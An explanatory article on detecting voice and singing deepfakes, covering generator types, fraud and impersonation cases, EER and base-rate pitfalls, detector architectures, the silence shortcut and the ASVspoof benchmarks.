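# Detecting fake speech and fake singing: the benchmarks, where detectors fail, and how audio compares with video

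## What is a voice deepfake, and how is a detector scored?

A voice deepfake is a recording in which software has produced the voice, usually to sound like a particular person. Researchers call recordings of real human voices "bona fide" and the fakes "spoofs", a term from work on protecting voice login systems against impostors. There are four kinds of generator, because the software can produce speech or singing, and can start from written material or from a recording of someone else.

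Text-to-speech (TTS) turns written text into speech, often in the voice of a chosen person. Voice conversion (VC) changes a recording of one person's speech to sound like another person, keeping the words. Singing voice synthesis (SVS) turns lyrics and a musical score into singing. Singing voice conversion (SVC) does the same for singing as VC does for speech, keeping both the words and the melody. Conversion preserves much of the human performance, such as its timing and emphasis, which a synthesiser has to generate.

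*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) tested listeners on speech from 138 TTS and VC systems. These included Tacotron 2, an older TTS design; VALL-E and Bark, which generate speech much as a language model generates text; and commercial services such as ElevenLabs. For singing, *SVDD Challenge 2024* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a public detection contest, used 14 systems to make its fakes, including DiffSinger for synthesis and variants of So-VITS-SVC for conversion.

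Underneath, most generators do the same four jobs, though newer ones often merge several of them into one network.

- **Content.** A synthesiser converts text or lyrics into a sequence of speech sounds with durations, while a converter extracts that sequence from the source recording and tries to leave the original speaker behind.
- **Pitch.** The software predicts a pitch curve for speech, and for a song it follows the score or the source singer.
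- **Voice identity.** This usually enters as a list of numbers computed from sample recordings of the target, though some systems retrain on that person's voice instead.
- **Waveform.** A vocoder turns a description of the sound's frequencies into audio, or else the generator predicts the discrete tokens of a neural audio codec (a learned audio compressor) and the codec's decoder turns them into sound.

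### Who is harmed

In November 2026 US prosecutors announced the indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). According to the indictment, the defendants emailed company accounting departments while posing as the chief executive. They then made a phone or video call, allegedly using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image, and referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, who gave instructions for wiring the money. Prosecutors also say that one defendant played lawyers from a handwritten script. If he used his own voice, a deepfake detector would not have caught that part of the scheme.

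Families are targets too: Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports one such case.

In music the dispute tends to be over impersonation and royalties. "I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven, went viral on TikTok in October 2025 and was on course to chart in the UK and the US. Streaming services then removed it after takedown notices alleging artist impersonation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race* reports that the producer, Harrison Walker, sang the vocal himself and then used Suno, an AI music generator, to convert it into a female voice. FAMM, the singer Jorja Smith's label, alleges that Walker made the voice sound like hers. The label also believes that an AI trained on Smith's catalogue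 wrote the lyrics and melody, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). Walker says he used AI only on the vocals.

A detector could settle very little of this dispute, because both sides agree that software altered the voice. The open questions are whether the result copies Smith and what music went into the training data, and neither can be resolved with a real-or-fake score. A detector would be more useful for sorting large catalogues. Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026) reports that Sony wants 260,000 AI songs taken down for imitating artists such as Adele and Harry Styles without permission.

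Deepfakes can also harm people whose recordings are genuine, because listeners may not believe them. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged single clips, about half of them fake. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, slightly less than the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. That seems plausible, though the players chose to take part, and some of the genuine clips came from internet recordings, which may be harder to judge than studio speech.

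### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each clip a numerical score. In the singing challenge, a higher score meant greater confidence that the clip came from a real singer, though some papers flip the sign. In many systems the score is the difference between two raw outputs of a network, so it isn't a probability and can be negative or well above 1. The user sets a threshold, and the detector labels clips that score at or above it as genuine and the rest as fake.

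A detector can pass a fake, which is called a false acceptance, or flag a genuine clip, which is called a false rejection or false alarm. Papers that treat "fake" as the positive class call a false alarm a false positive. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine clips.

Because the two error rates trade off against each other, researchers usually compare detectors by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the two are the same. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives a formal definition. Write FRR(τ) for the share of genuine clips that score below a threshold τ, and FAR(τ) for the share of fakes that score at or above it. Then

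$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\min_{\tau} |\text{FRR}(\tau) - \text{FAR}(\tau)|, \qquad \text{EER} = \frac{\text{FRR}(\hat{\tau}) + \text{FAR}(\hat{\tau})}{2}.$$

The average is there because, with a limited number of clips, the two rates may never match exactly.

Suppose a test set has five genuine clips that score 10, 9, 8, 7 and 4, and five fakes that score 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Threshold | Genuine clips rejected | Fakes accepted |
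|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 7.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 5.5, so the EER is 20%. Without the fake that scored 1, the detector would accept one of four fakes (25%) and still reject 20% of the genuine clips at that threshold. No other threshold would bring the two rates closer together, so the EER would be their average, 22.5%.

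For this detector, a threshold of 6.5 is better than 5.5 because it rejects the same one genuine clip and lets no fakes through. The EER marks the point where the two error rates are equal, which may not be the best threshold to use. The difference looks large here because there are only ten clips, but even with a large test set, a bank that worries more about fakes than about annoying customers would want a different threshold from the EER point.

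The other common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine clips flagged. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ten clips above make 25 pairs of one genuine clip and one fake. The detector gets two pairs wrong, because it ranks the genuine clip with score 4 as more suspicious than the fakes with scores 5 and 6. It orders the other 23 correctly, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92.

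### When fakes are rare

Each error rate is calculated over only the real clips or only the fakes, so neither the EER nor the AUC depends on how common fakes are in the test set. This makes them convenient for comparing detectors, but they don't show what share of a detector's alarms will be correct.

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. A detector that misclassifies 5% of both fake clips and genuine ones is realistic, because the reference detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their human players was right 94.5% of the time. If such a detector checks 100,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, it catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine clips. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or just under 2%, are correct.

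In general, if a share *p* of the clips are fakes, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FAR})}{p\,(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FRR}}.$$

When *p* is tiny, false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator. For half the alarms in this example to be right, with the detector still catching 95 fakes, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, or roughly one genuine clip in 1,050.

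The alarms are still useful, because a flagged clip has about a 1 in 54 chance of being fake, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random clip. That is a decent reason to call someone back on a known number, but not to freeze an account or delete a song. An organisation that did either automatically would mostly be punishing people whose clips were genuine.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks, because their clips are often mostly fakes. The training set for the singing challenge has 72,235 fakes and 12,169 genuine clips. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses part of a speech benchmark, ASVspoof 2021 DF, in which 96% of the clips are fakes. On that mix, the same detector, with 5% error on each class, would be right in about 99.8% of its alarms.

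### Why a threshold may fail on new data

Calculating the EER involves choosing a threshold after the test, using the correct labels. Researchers often describe the EER as independent of the threshold, in the sense that nobody has to supply one. A phone company screening tomorrow's calls has no labels for them, so it has to fix a threshold beforehand without knowing whether it will still fit.

If a new microphone or audio format lowers the scores of all ten example clips by 3, the genuine clips score 7, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and the fakes 3, 2, 0, −1 and −2. The order hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.92 and the EER is still 20%, now at a threshold of 2.5. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 5.5, the detector accepts no fakes and rejects three of the five genuine clips.

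Zhou and Wang measured the same effect in a real detector. They took SSL-AASIST, a widely used system trained on the speech benchmark ASVspoof 2019 LA, and fixed its threshold at the EER point for that benchmark, where the EER was 0.21%. Then they ran it unchanged on In-the-Wild, 31,779 clips collected from the internet. At the fixed threshold, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, even though its EER of 11.2% on those clips suggests a worse but usable detector. On the ASVspoof 2021 DF clips, the fixed threshold rejected 33.9% of the genuine speech, and the EER was 7.9%.

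Zhou and Wang conclude that the detector fails on In-the-Wild mainly because of its threshold, not its ranking of clips. The size of the numbers supports this, but the ranking also got much worse. The EER rose to 11.2%, about fifty times the original, and no choice of threshold can undo that. In the earlier set of 100,000 clips, a detector with these fixed-threshold error rates would flag about 78,600 genuine ones. Only 0.13% of the clips it flagged would be fake, barely better than picking clips at random.

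Zhou and Wang tried to repair the threshold with seven corrections that need no labels from the new data. They prove that any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the EER unchanged, as the shift by 3 did above. Such a correction may therefore make a deployed detector usable again without changing its EER, and the improvement won't show in a paper that reports only the EER.

Their best result on In-the-Wild came from a method that assumes the top quarter of the scores are genuine and the bottom quarter are fake, then refits the decision rule to those guesses. It cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%, though the detector still rejected 47.3% of the genuine clips. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, the same method made the detector accept every clip. Because 96% of the clips in that set are fake, most of the top quarter was fake too, so the method's assumption was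 wrong. The share of fakes therefore affects how likely an alarm is to be correct, and an operator who misjudges that share can make the threshold worse while trying to fix it.

Zhou and Wang tested only one detector, and other designs may shift by different amounts. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in detectors, gives their finding some support. In that study, false alarms rose above 70% when the type of fake differed from the one used to set the threshold. Adjusting the thresholds equalised false alarm rates for men and women, but where the training data skewed towards women, the share of fakes caught fell from 97–99% to 84–92%. The difference in EER between the sexes did not change, because moving a threshold does not reorder the scores.

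Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers publish the EER together with both error rates at a threshold carried over from the training benchmark. The EER alone is still the usual headline figure.

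## How does a voice deepfake detector work?

A detector has a front end that turns audio into features and a back end that turns the features into a score. Many detectors take about four seconds of audio at a time, cropping longer recordings and repeating or padding shorter ones. At 16 kHz, a standard sampling rate for speech, four seconds of audio is 64,000 numbers. A single number carries almost no evidence about whether the voice is real, so the front end has to combine many of them into useful features.

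### Features chosen by hand

Linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) describe the balance between low and high frequencies, moment by moment. In *SVDD 2024*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2024) used them for one of the singing challenge's two baseline detectors, with windows of 512 samples, a hop of 160 samples and 60 coefficients. *CtrSVDD* (2024), the paper behind the challenge's dataset, lists 20 frequency filters. With those settings, the calculation for a four-second clip goes as follows.

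1. Cut the clip into overlapping windows of 512 samples (32 milliseconds), starting a new one every 160 samples (10 milliseconds). This gives 397 windows, each short enough for the sound inside it to be fairly steady.
2. Compute each window's spectrum with a Fourier transform, which measures the energy at 257 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. This step keeps the energy and throws away the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle.
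3. Add up the energy in 20 overlapping triangular bands. In a linear filter bank the bands all have the same width, here about 762 Hz, and their centres are 381 Hz apart.
4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy, so that quiet bands still count next to loud ones.
5. Apply a cosine transform to the 20 logarithms. If $E_m$ is the energy in band *m*, the coefficients are

$$c_k = \sum_{m=1}^{20} \log(E_m)\,\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi k}{20}\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right], \qquad k = 0, \dots, 19.$$

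The first coefficient, $c_0$, measures overall level. The next compares the low bands with the high ones, and later coefficients measure finer variations across the spectrum.

Twenty bands yield 20 coefficients per window. The LFCC baseline in *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), the speech benchmark's own paper, adds the rate at which each coefficient changes from window to window and the rate at which that rate changes, for a total of 60 numbers per window. The singing baseline presumably does the same. The clip is now a grid of 397 by 60 numbers.

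LFCCs differ from MFCCs, an older feature, mainly in having equal-width bands. MFCC bands get wider at high frequencies, roughly following human hearing. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey, describes LFCCs as better at finding high-frequency artefacts. Ten of the 20 linear bands are centred above 4,000 Hz, compared with five in a standard MFCC bank of the same size.

Even with a fixed recipe like this, the features depend on the software. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *LFCC* function, the output depends on the loudest point in the input, so splitting the same audio into snippets can change its features. That could matter for a detector trained on whole clips and then used to screen a live call in pieces.

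### Learning from the raw waveform

LFCCs take little computation, but their design fixes in advance which information to discard. A front end that works on the raw waveform leaves more of that decision to training. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) adapted one such network, RawNet2, from recognising speakers to detecting fakes.

Its first layer slides 128 short filters along the 64,000 samples. An unconstrained filter of 129 samples would have 129 adjustable values, and filters like that learn slowly and tend to be noisy when training data is scarce. A SincConv layer therefore restricts each filter to passing a single band of frequencies, which takes only two values, the lower cut-off $f_1$ and the upper cut-off $f_2$:

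$$g[n] = 2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2f_1 n).$$

Tak and colleagues fixed even those two values because the network overfit when it learned its own bands from training data with only six kinds of fake. Six residual blocks, which are stacks of small learned filters, then shrink the output from 21,290 time steps to 29. A recurrent layer condenses those steps into 1,024 numbers, and the last layer produces one output for "genuine" and one for "fake".

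RawNet2 did worse overall than a detector that paired high-resolution LFCCs with a simple statistical model, but much better on A17, a voice conversion attack that had defeated most systems. Its error score on A17, which counts the voice login system's errors as well as the detector's, was 0.18, against 0.35 for the LFCC detector. Combining the two detectors cut the overall EER from 3.50% to 1.12%, so the raw waveform contained useful evidence that the LFCCs had lost.

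### Graph attention over frequency and time

A generator may leave a flaw in one frequency band throughout the clip, or across all bands for an instant. The detector AASIST (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) checks for both kinds of flaw and for links between them.

The detector first passes the audio through 70 sinc filters and treats their output as a picture, with frequency on one axis and time on the other. Six residual blocks process this picture, and the detector builds two graphs from the result. The spectral graph has a node for each frequency position, which holds the strongest values at that position across all time steps. The temporal graph has a node for each time step, which holds the strongest values at that step across all frequencies.

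Every node is connected to every other. For nodes with features $h_i$ and $h_j$, the network multiplies the two lists element by element and uses a learned vector $w$ to turn the result into an attention weight. In simplified form,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(w^{\top}(h_i \odot h_j)\right), \qquad h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W h_j.$$

Each node becomes a weighted mixture of the others, with weights learned in training so that the nodes most relevant to it count most. A pooling step then scores the nodes and drops the lowest-scoring ones. The first round drops half of the spectral nodes and 30% of the temporal nodes.

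AASIST then joins the two graphs, using separate attention vectors for frequency–frequency, time–time and frequency–time pairs. An extra "stack node" collects information from all the other nodes but sends none back. Two copies of this stage run in parallel, and the network keeps the larger of their outputs at each position, so one copy can detect a flaw the other misses. The final layer computes the score from the stack node and the maximum and average over the other nodes.

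The network has only 297,000 adjustable values. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, its EER averaged 1.13% over three runs, with a best of 0.83%. The average rose to 1.44% without the separate attention vectors, 1.35% without the parallel copies, and 1.21% without the stack node. The last increase may well be noise, because an earlier design by some of the same researchers varied between 1.19% and 2.06% when they changed only the random seed.

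### Self-supervised front ends

Today AASIST often serves as the back end to a much larger pretrained network. *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes this setup step by step. The pretrained network is a self-supervised speech model, which developers train by hiding stretches of unlabelled recordings and having the model work out what is missing. wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual version, XLS-R, learn to pick the right sound unit for each gap from among decoys. HuBERT and WavLM sort short frames of speech into clusters and learn to predict which cluster a hidden frame belongs to.

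These models are far larger than AASIST. The WavLM Base model that Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, studied has about 94 million adjustable values and learned from 960 hours of speech. It describes each 20 milliseconds of audio with 768 numbers, and does so again at each of its 12 layers. A four-second clip therefore yields 12 grids of 199 by 768, which the detector has to combine. A common method is a weighted sum,

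$$h_t = \sum_{l=1}^{12} w_l\, h_t^{(l)},$$

in which training sets the layer weights $w_l$. Other systems average the layers, pick one, or use attention to choose among them.

Early layers represent acoustic detail most directly, while middle layers better represent speech sounds and words. This suggests that early layers would be more useful for detecting fakes. The evidence mostly supports this, but the best layer depends on the dataset. Elabid and Arar got the best results from layer 5 on ASVspoof 2019 and from layer 4 on In-the-Wild. Another study they cite found layer 11 best on the newer ASVspoof 5.

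Self-supervised front ends became standard because they beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In *Teffic-Audio*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with the same recipe and pooled their scores over 14 test sets. AASIST on the raw waveform had an EER of 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for WavLM Large, 4.4% for the largest XLS-R they tried and 1.5% for w2v-BERT 2.0. They built the recipe around w2v-BERT, which may have favoured it, but model size can't explain its whole lead. A cut-down version with 106 million parameters had an EER of 3.3%, while the slightly larger WavLM Base had 9.4%.

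No encoder is clearly the best. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) found that wav2vec 2.0 models generally outperformed WavLM and Whisper, a speech recognition model, but in tests by Lin and colleagues, WavLM Large outperformed the smaller XLS-R. Songs are a partial exception to the overall trend. Using isolated vocals from the harder of two song collections, Zhang and colleagues got 24.1% with XLS-R and 14.9% with a raw waveform.

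Among the detectors in use in 2026, much of the variety is in the back end:

| Design | How it combines the encoder's features |
|---|---|
| AASIST | Graph attention over frequency and time |
| SLS | Gives more weight to the most useful layers |
| CA-MHFA | Several attention heads, each covering neighbouring frames |
| XLSR-Mamba | Carries a running summary through the clip |
| MoLEx | Routes the clip through different "expert" modules |
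| Teffic-Audio | Four attention heads, each giving a weighted mean and spread |

### Alethia: pretraining on deepfakes

All these back ends can use only the information that the encoder has learned to keep. Zhu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alethia* that the usual pretraining keeps the wrong information for detecting fakes. Predicting sound units teaches a model to recognize what someone said, but sorting frames into clusters can erase the small flaws that a generator leaves.

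The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of pretraining wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 1,000 hours of mixed real and fake speech. They then fine-tuned these models as detectors and tested them on 50 datasets. Three of the four versions got slightly worse, and the fourth improved by only 0.3 points. They also measured how much HuBERT's clusters reveal about whether a frame is fake and which speech sound it contains. With 500 clusters, the scores were 0.111 and 0.680, respectively.

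Alethia replaces the clusters with two other tasks. A "teacher", an existing model such as WavLM Large, processes the complete audio, while the new model gets the same audio with parts hidden. The new model averages its own layers into a single summary. From that summary it has to predict the teacher's raw features at six depths, with no clustering. A second network has to rebuild the complete spectrogram from the same summary by flow matching, in which it learns how to move random noise step by step towards the target. Training minimises

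$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{features}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spectrogram}}$$

over 19,000 hours of speech, about half of it fake.

After fine-tuning on up to 12,000 hours of labelled speech, the larger Alethia had an average EER of 5.2% on the 50 datasets, against 6.0% for an XLS-R model of the same size. The smaller Alethia averaged 6.9%, against 8.0% for WavLM Large. Both also did better on singing than general-purpose encoders of similar size, without training on songs. Removing the spectrogram task raised the EER by only 0.5 points overall, but by 5.6 points on fakes from diffusion and flow-matching generators. These results are decent evidence for the idea, though the improvement over XLS-R is modest and Zhu and colleagues work for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection.

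### Training the detector

The standard training loss is binary cross-entropy. If the detector gives a clip probability *p* of being fake, and *y* is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip, the loss is

$$-\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right].$$

Cross-entropy loss is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. But when a training set has tens of thousands of easy clips, their small losses can add up and outweigh those of the hard clips. Focal loss reduces this effect by multiplying each clip's loss by $(1-p_t)^{\gamma}$, where $p_t$ is the probability the detector assigns to the correct answer. The singing baseline in CtrSVDD uses $\gamma = 2$. With that setting, the loss for a clip with $p_t = 0.5$ is about 1,350 times the loss for one with $p_t = 0.95$, compared with about 14 times under cross-entropy.

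Other methods change the training data, or what the detector tries to model:

| Method | What it does | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Draws equally from each generator and each source of real speech | Big datasets dominating training |
| RawBoost | Adds distortion, clicks and coloured noise | Unfamiliar microphones and channels |
| Room and codec simulation | Adds echo, or compresses and decompresses the clip | Unfamiliar rooms, phone lines and uploads |
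| Vocoder resynthesis | Runs genuine speech through a vocoder and labels the result fake | Shortcuts based on speaker, wording or background |
| One-class training | Learns a compact description of genuine speech | Generators absent from training |

Lin and colleagues added several of these one at a time. A detector trained on a plain mixture of public datasets had a pooled EER of 7.2%. Balanced sampling cut it to 6.5%, and extra genuine speech from other sources cut it to 5.4%. Adding RawBoost alone, a default choice for years, raised the EER slightly to 5.9%, although it helped on some test sets. Replacing it with a wider mix of RawBoost, noise, echo, codecs and dropped packets cut the EER to 1.5%.

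Vocoder resynthesis is useful because the genuine and fake versions of a clip share the same speaker, words, pauses and room. LibriSeVoc, one of the datasets in Lin and colleagues' mixture, has 13,201 genuine clips and 79,206 fakes, or six vocoder versions of each original. But this method teaches a detector only the traces that vocoders leave. A voice converter that edits the waveform directly, as A17 does, might not leave any.

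One-class training is appealing because real speech changes less than generators do. In its strict form, the detector trains only on genuine recordings and flags anything that differs from them. Tak and colleagues reported that they and many others had failed to make this work on ASVspoof 2019. A softer version, OC-softmax, also trains on fakes but pulls only the genuine clips into a tight group. Jung and colleagues list an LFCC detector of this type with an EER of 2.19% on the same benchmark, a good result, though AASIST does better.

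### Which traces do detectors use?

The evidence is strongest for vocoder traces. Teffic-Audio had an EER of 0.000% on LibriSeVoc's test clips, where the vocoder is meant to be the only difference between real and fake. A detector can therefore identify fakes from vocoder traces alone, at least when its training data includes examples from the same dataset.

High frequencies are a less certain cue. Their usefulness is one argument for using LFCCs, and *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) describes DFSincNet, a raw-waveform detector designed to emphasise them. But Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, found no consistent pattern across datasets. They recorded which neurons in XLS-R and HuBERT respond differently to real and fake speech, then measured how much that difference overlaps with the model's response to other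 properties, such as frequency band or silence. Frequency accounted for roughly 1% to 5% of the difference, depending on the dataset. The method measures only overlap, so it can't prove that a detector needs a given cue.

The role of phase in detection is still mostly conjecture. Tak and colleagues suspected that A17 leaves flaws in the phase, which LFCCs discard and RawNet2 can use, but they had not tested this.

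In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned WavLM with three back ends and marked the moments that most influenced each score in 100 recordings. They also removed cues and rescored the audio. The AASIST version appeared to depend on silence and background, the CA-MHFA version on individual speech sounds, and the SLS version on word endings and gaps in the spectrum. Natural breaths pushed all three towards "genuine", though the researchers didn't test breathing separately.

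The removal tests only partly support this account. When Staněk and colleagues replaced the features of non-speech frames with something close to average genuine silence, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes at its old threshold. They call the effect catastrophic, but the EER rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. The replacement shifted nearly all the scores together, and the detector could still rank real speech above fake using other evidence. Smoothing out the loudest speech sounds raised AASIST's EER to 17.8% and left CA-MHFA's almost unchanged, the opposite of what one would expect if CA-MHFA depended on those sounds. The researchers suggest that CA-MHFA relied on other consonants and word boundaries instead, which is possible but untested.

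A detector can also respond to the recording's source. In the same study, most of the most confident errors involved heavy compression, and all three detectors tended to classify compressed genuine speech as fake. Lin and colleagues got better results by adding more kinds of genuine speech, which also suggests that the source affects detection.

#### The silence shortcut

The best-documented shortcut is silence in ASVspoof 2019, where genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end than fakes do. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that developers usually trim silence from the training data for text-to-speech systems, so the output starts and stops abruptly. When they gave a small network only the length of each clip's opening silence, it reached an EER of 15.1%.

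Full detectors used the cue too. One network's EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from the test clips only. RawNet2's rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed the silence from its training clips. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already reported a similar problem in the benchmark's replay recordings. Silence can be legitimate evidence, because silence in a real recording contains faint room and microphone noise that a generator may fail to copy. But the length of the silence mostly reflects how people prepared the files.

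Newer front ends haven't removed the problem. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) combined five specialised detectors with a module that uses only silence lengths. The module gave very strong evidence against one type of ASVspoof 2019 fake on which the other five were weak. Elabid and Arar kept WavLM frozen and trained only a small classifier on each layer. When they trimmed just the test clips, the EER rose at all 12 layers, by 6.3 to 19.9 points. WavLM hadn't trained on any labelled fakes, so the small classifier was enough to pick up the shortcut. Low error rates on this benchmark, including AASIST's 0.83%, may therefore be partly due to how the files were prepared.

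More varied training data seems to make detectors rely less on silence. Xiao and colleagues found that, in XLS-R before any fine-tuning, silence accounted for 14.1% of the real–fake difference on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.3% on In-the-Wild, after adjusting for the number of independent patterns involved. Fine-tuning on ASVspoof 2019 raised those figures to 30.0% and 9.9%, so the reliance on silence extended to recordings where it had been almost absent. Fine-tuning instead on ASVspoof 5, which has more varied and more modern fakes, raised them only to 18.6% and 1.5%.

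## What do the speech benchmarks test, and what scores do detectors reach?

A benchmark specifies which recordings a detector may train on and which ones determine its score. Many speech benchmarks follow the layout of ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015 as research on protecting voice logins. Researchers trained many of their released detectors on data from the 2019 edition.

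### The ASVspoof 2019 layout

*ASVspoof 2019* covers two kinds of attack. In logical access (LA), the attacker feeds synthetic or converted speech straight into the system, as a caller to a bank might. In physical access (PA), the attacker plays a recording of the real customer to a microphone. Deepfake research mostly uses the LA part, which the organisers divided like this:

| Part | Speakers | Genuine clips | Fakes | Generators |
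|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | The same 6 |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13, of which 11 are new |

Developers train their detector on the training part, use the development part to choose between versions of it, and report its score on the evaluation part. No speaker appears in more than one part. But the training and development fakes come from the same four text-to-speech and two voice-conversion systems, so choosing a version by its development score favours detectors that are good at detecting fakes from those six systems. Only the evaluation part includes fakes from new generators, and some of these 11 generators use techniques similar to the original six.

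The evaluation is less demanding about genuine speech than about fake speech. All 107 speakers come from VCTK, a collection of English recordings made in a nearly echo-free chamber, so the recording conditions stay the same between training and evaluation even though the generators change. A detector can therefore score well without being able to recognise genuine speech recorded on a cheap phone.

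Later benchmarks, including the main one for singing, kept the rule that most of the test generators should be new.

### From 2015 to ASVspoof 5

The 2015 contest used text-to-speech and voice-conversion fakes, and the 2017 contest used replayed recordings. The 2019 contest combined all three. It simulated the replays in 27 virtual rooms, with nine attack set-ups in each. The *ASVspoof 2019* results paper reports that the best entries from the 62 teams beat both of the organisers' baseline detectors, often easily, but that scores depended heavily on a few attacks and rooms.

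In 2021 the organisers sent the LA clips through telephone and internet calling networks. They also added a deepfake (DF) task, which uses compressed audio like that posted online and doesn't involve protecting a voice login. Its test set has 22,617 genuine clips and 589,212 fakes from more than 100 generators, according to *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2024). For the first time, teams received no training data that matched the test.

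In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) called the results "extremely encouraging" because the LA and DF scores were close to those of earlier editions. But in a later paper, also titled *ASVspoof 2021*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the DF detectors were fairly robust to compression but generalised poorly from one source of recordings to another.

ASVspoof 5, from 2024, fixed several problems at once. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe the changes:

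- The genuine speech comes from volunteers' audiobook recordings on all sorts of equipment, with 737 speakers in the main evaluation set.
- Training, development and evaluation each have their own generators, so the development score is now a test of new fakes too.
- The people who made the development and evaluation fakes could try them on stand-in detectors and tune their generators to get past them.
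- Some fakes also pass through filters designed to fool a detector or a voice login.
- The evaluation clips have no silence at the start or end, which removes the best-known shortcut in the 2019 data.

RawNet2 and AASIST, which had done well on the 2019 data, had EERs of 36.0% and 29.1% on the new evaluation set, even when trained on the new training set. The best team that used only the official data had an EER of 8.6%. In the open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained speech models, the best EER was 2.6%.

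Several teams entered both conditions. The winner of the open condition scored 14.3% with the official data, and another team improved from 26.2% to 3.4% when it moved to the open condition. One team entered the open condition without a pretrained model and stayed at 9.2%. The teams may have changed other things between entries, but these results are strong evidence that pretrained front ends caused much of the improvement.

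Wang and colleagues also stopped using the EER as the main measure. They assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine clip. After rescaling, the cost at a threshold τ is

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = 1.9\,\text{FRR}(\tau) + \text{FAR}(\tau).$$

The organisers ranked detectors by the lowest cost each could reach at any threshold. They also calculated the cost at the threshold their assumptions imply, about −0.64 for properly calibrated scores. At that threshold, the winner of the open condition accepted every fake, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold. This is easy to fix, but it shows that even the best teams had paid little attention to choosing a threshold.

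Detectors have since brought the error on all these sets close to zero. The last column gives the lowest EER among the systems that *Teffic-Audio* compares, as of July 2026:

| Evaluation set | Genuine clips | Fakes | Lowest EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 7,355 | 63,882 | 0.04% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 22,617 | 589,212 | 0.01% |
| ASVspoof 5, main track | 138,688 | 542,086 | 0.38% |

The first two scores are from the same commercial detector, SpeakSure, which has an EER of 12.9% on ASVspoof 5. A near-perfect score on the older sets is therefore a poor predictor of performance, even on the next edition of the same contest.

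### Testing on 14 datasets at once

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard to expose this kind of failure. It scores every detector on the same 14 test sets. Four come from ASVspoof and four from ADD, a series of Chinese and English contests. The others include In-the-Wild; SONAR, which contains speech from recent TTS systems; and CodecFake, which contains speech that a neural audio codec has compressed and rebuilt.

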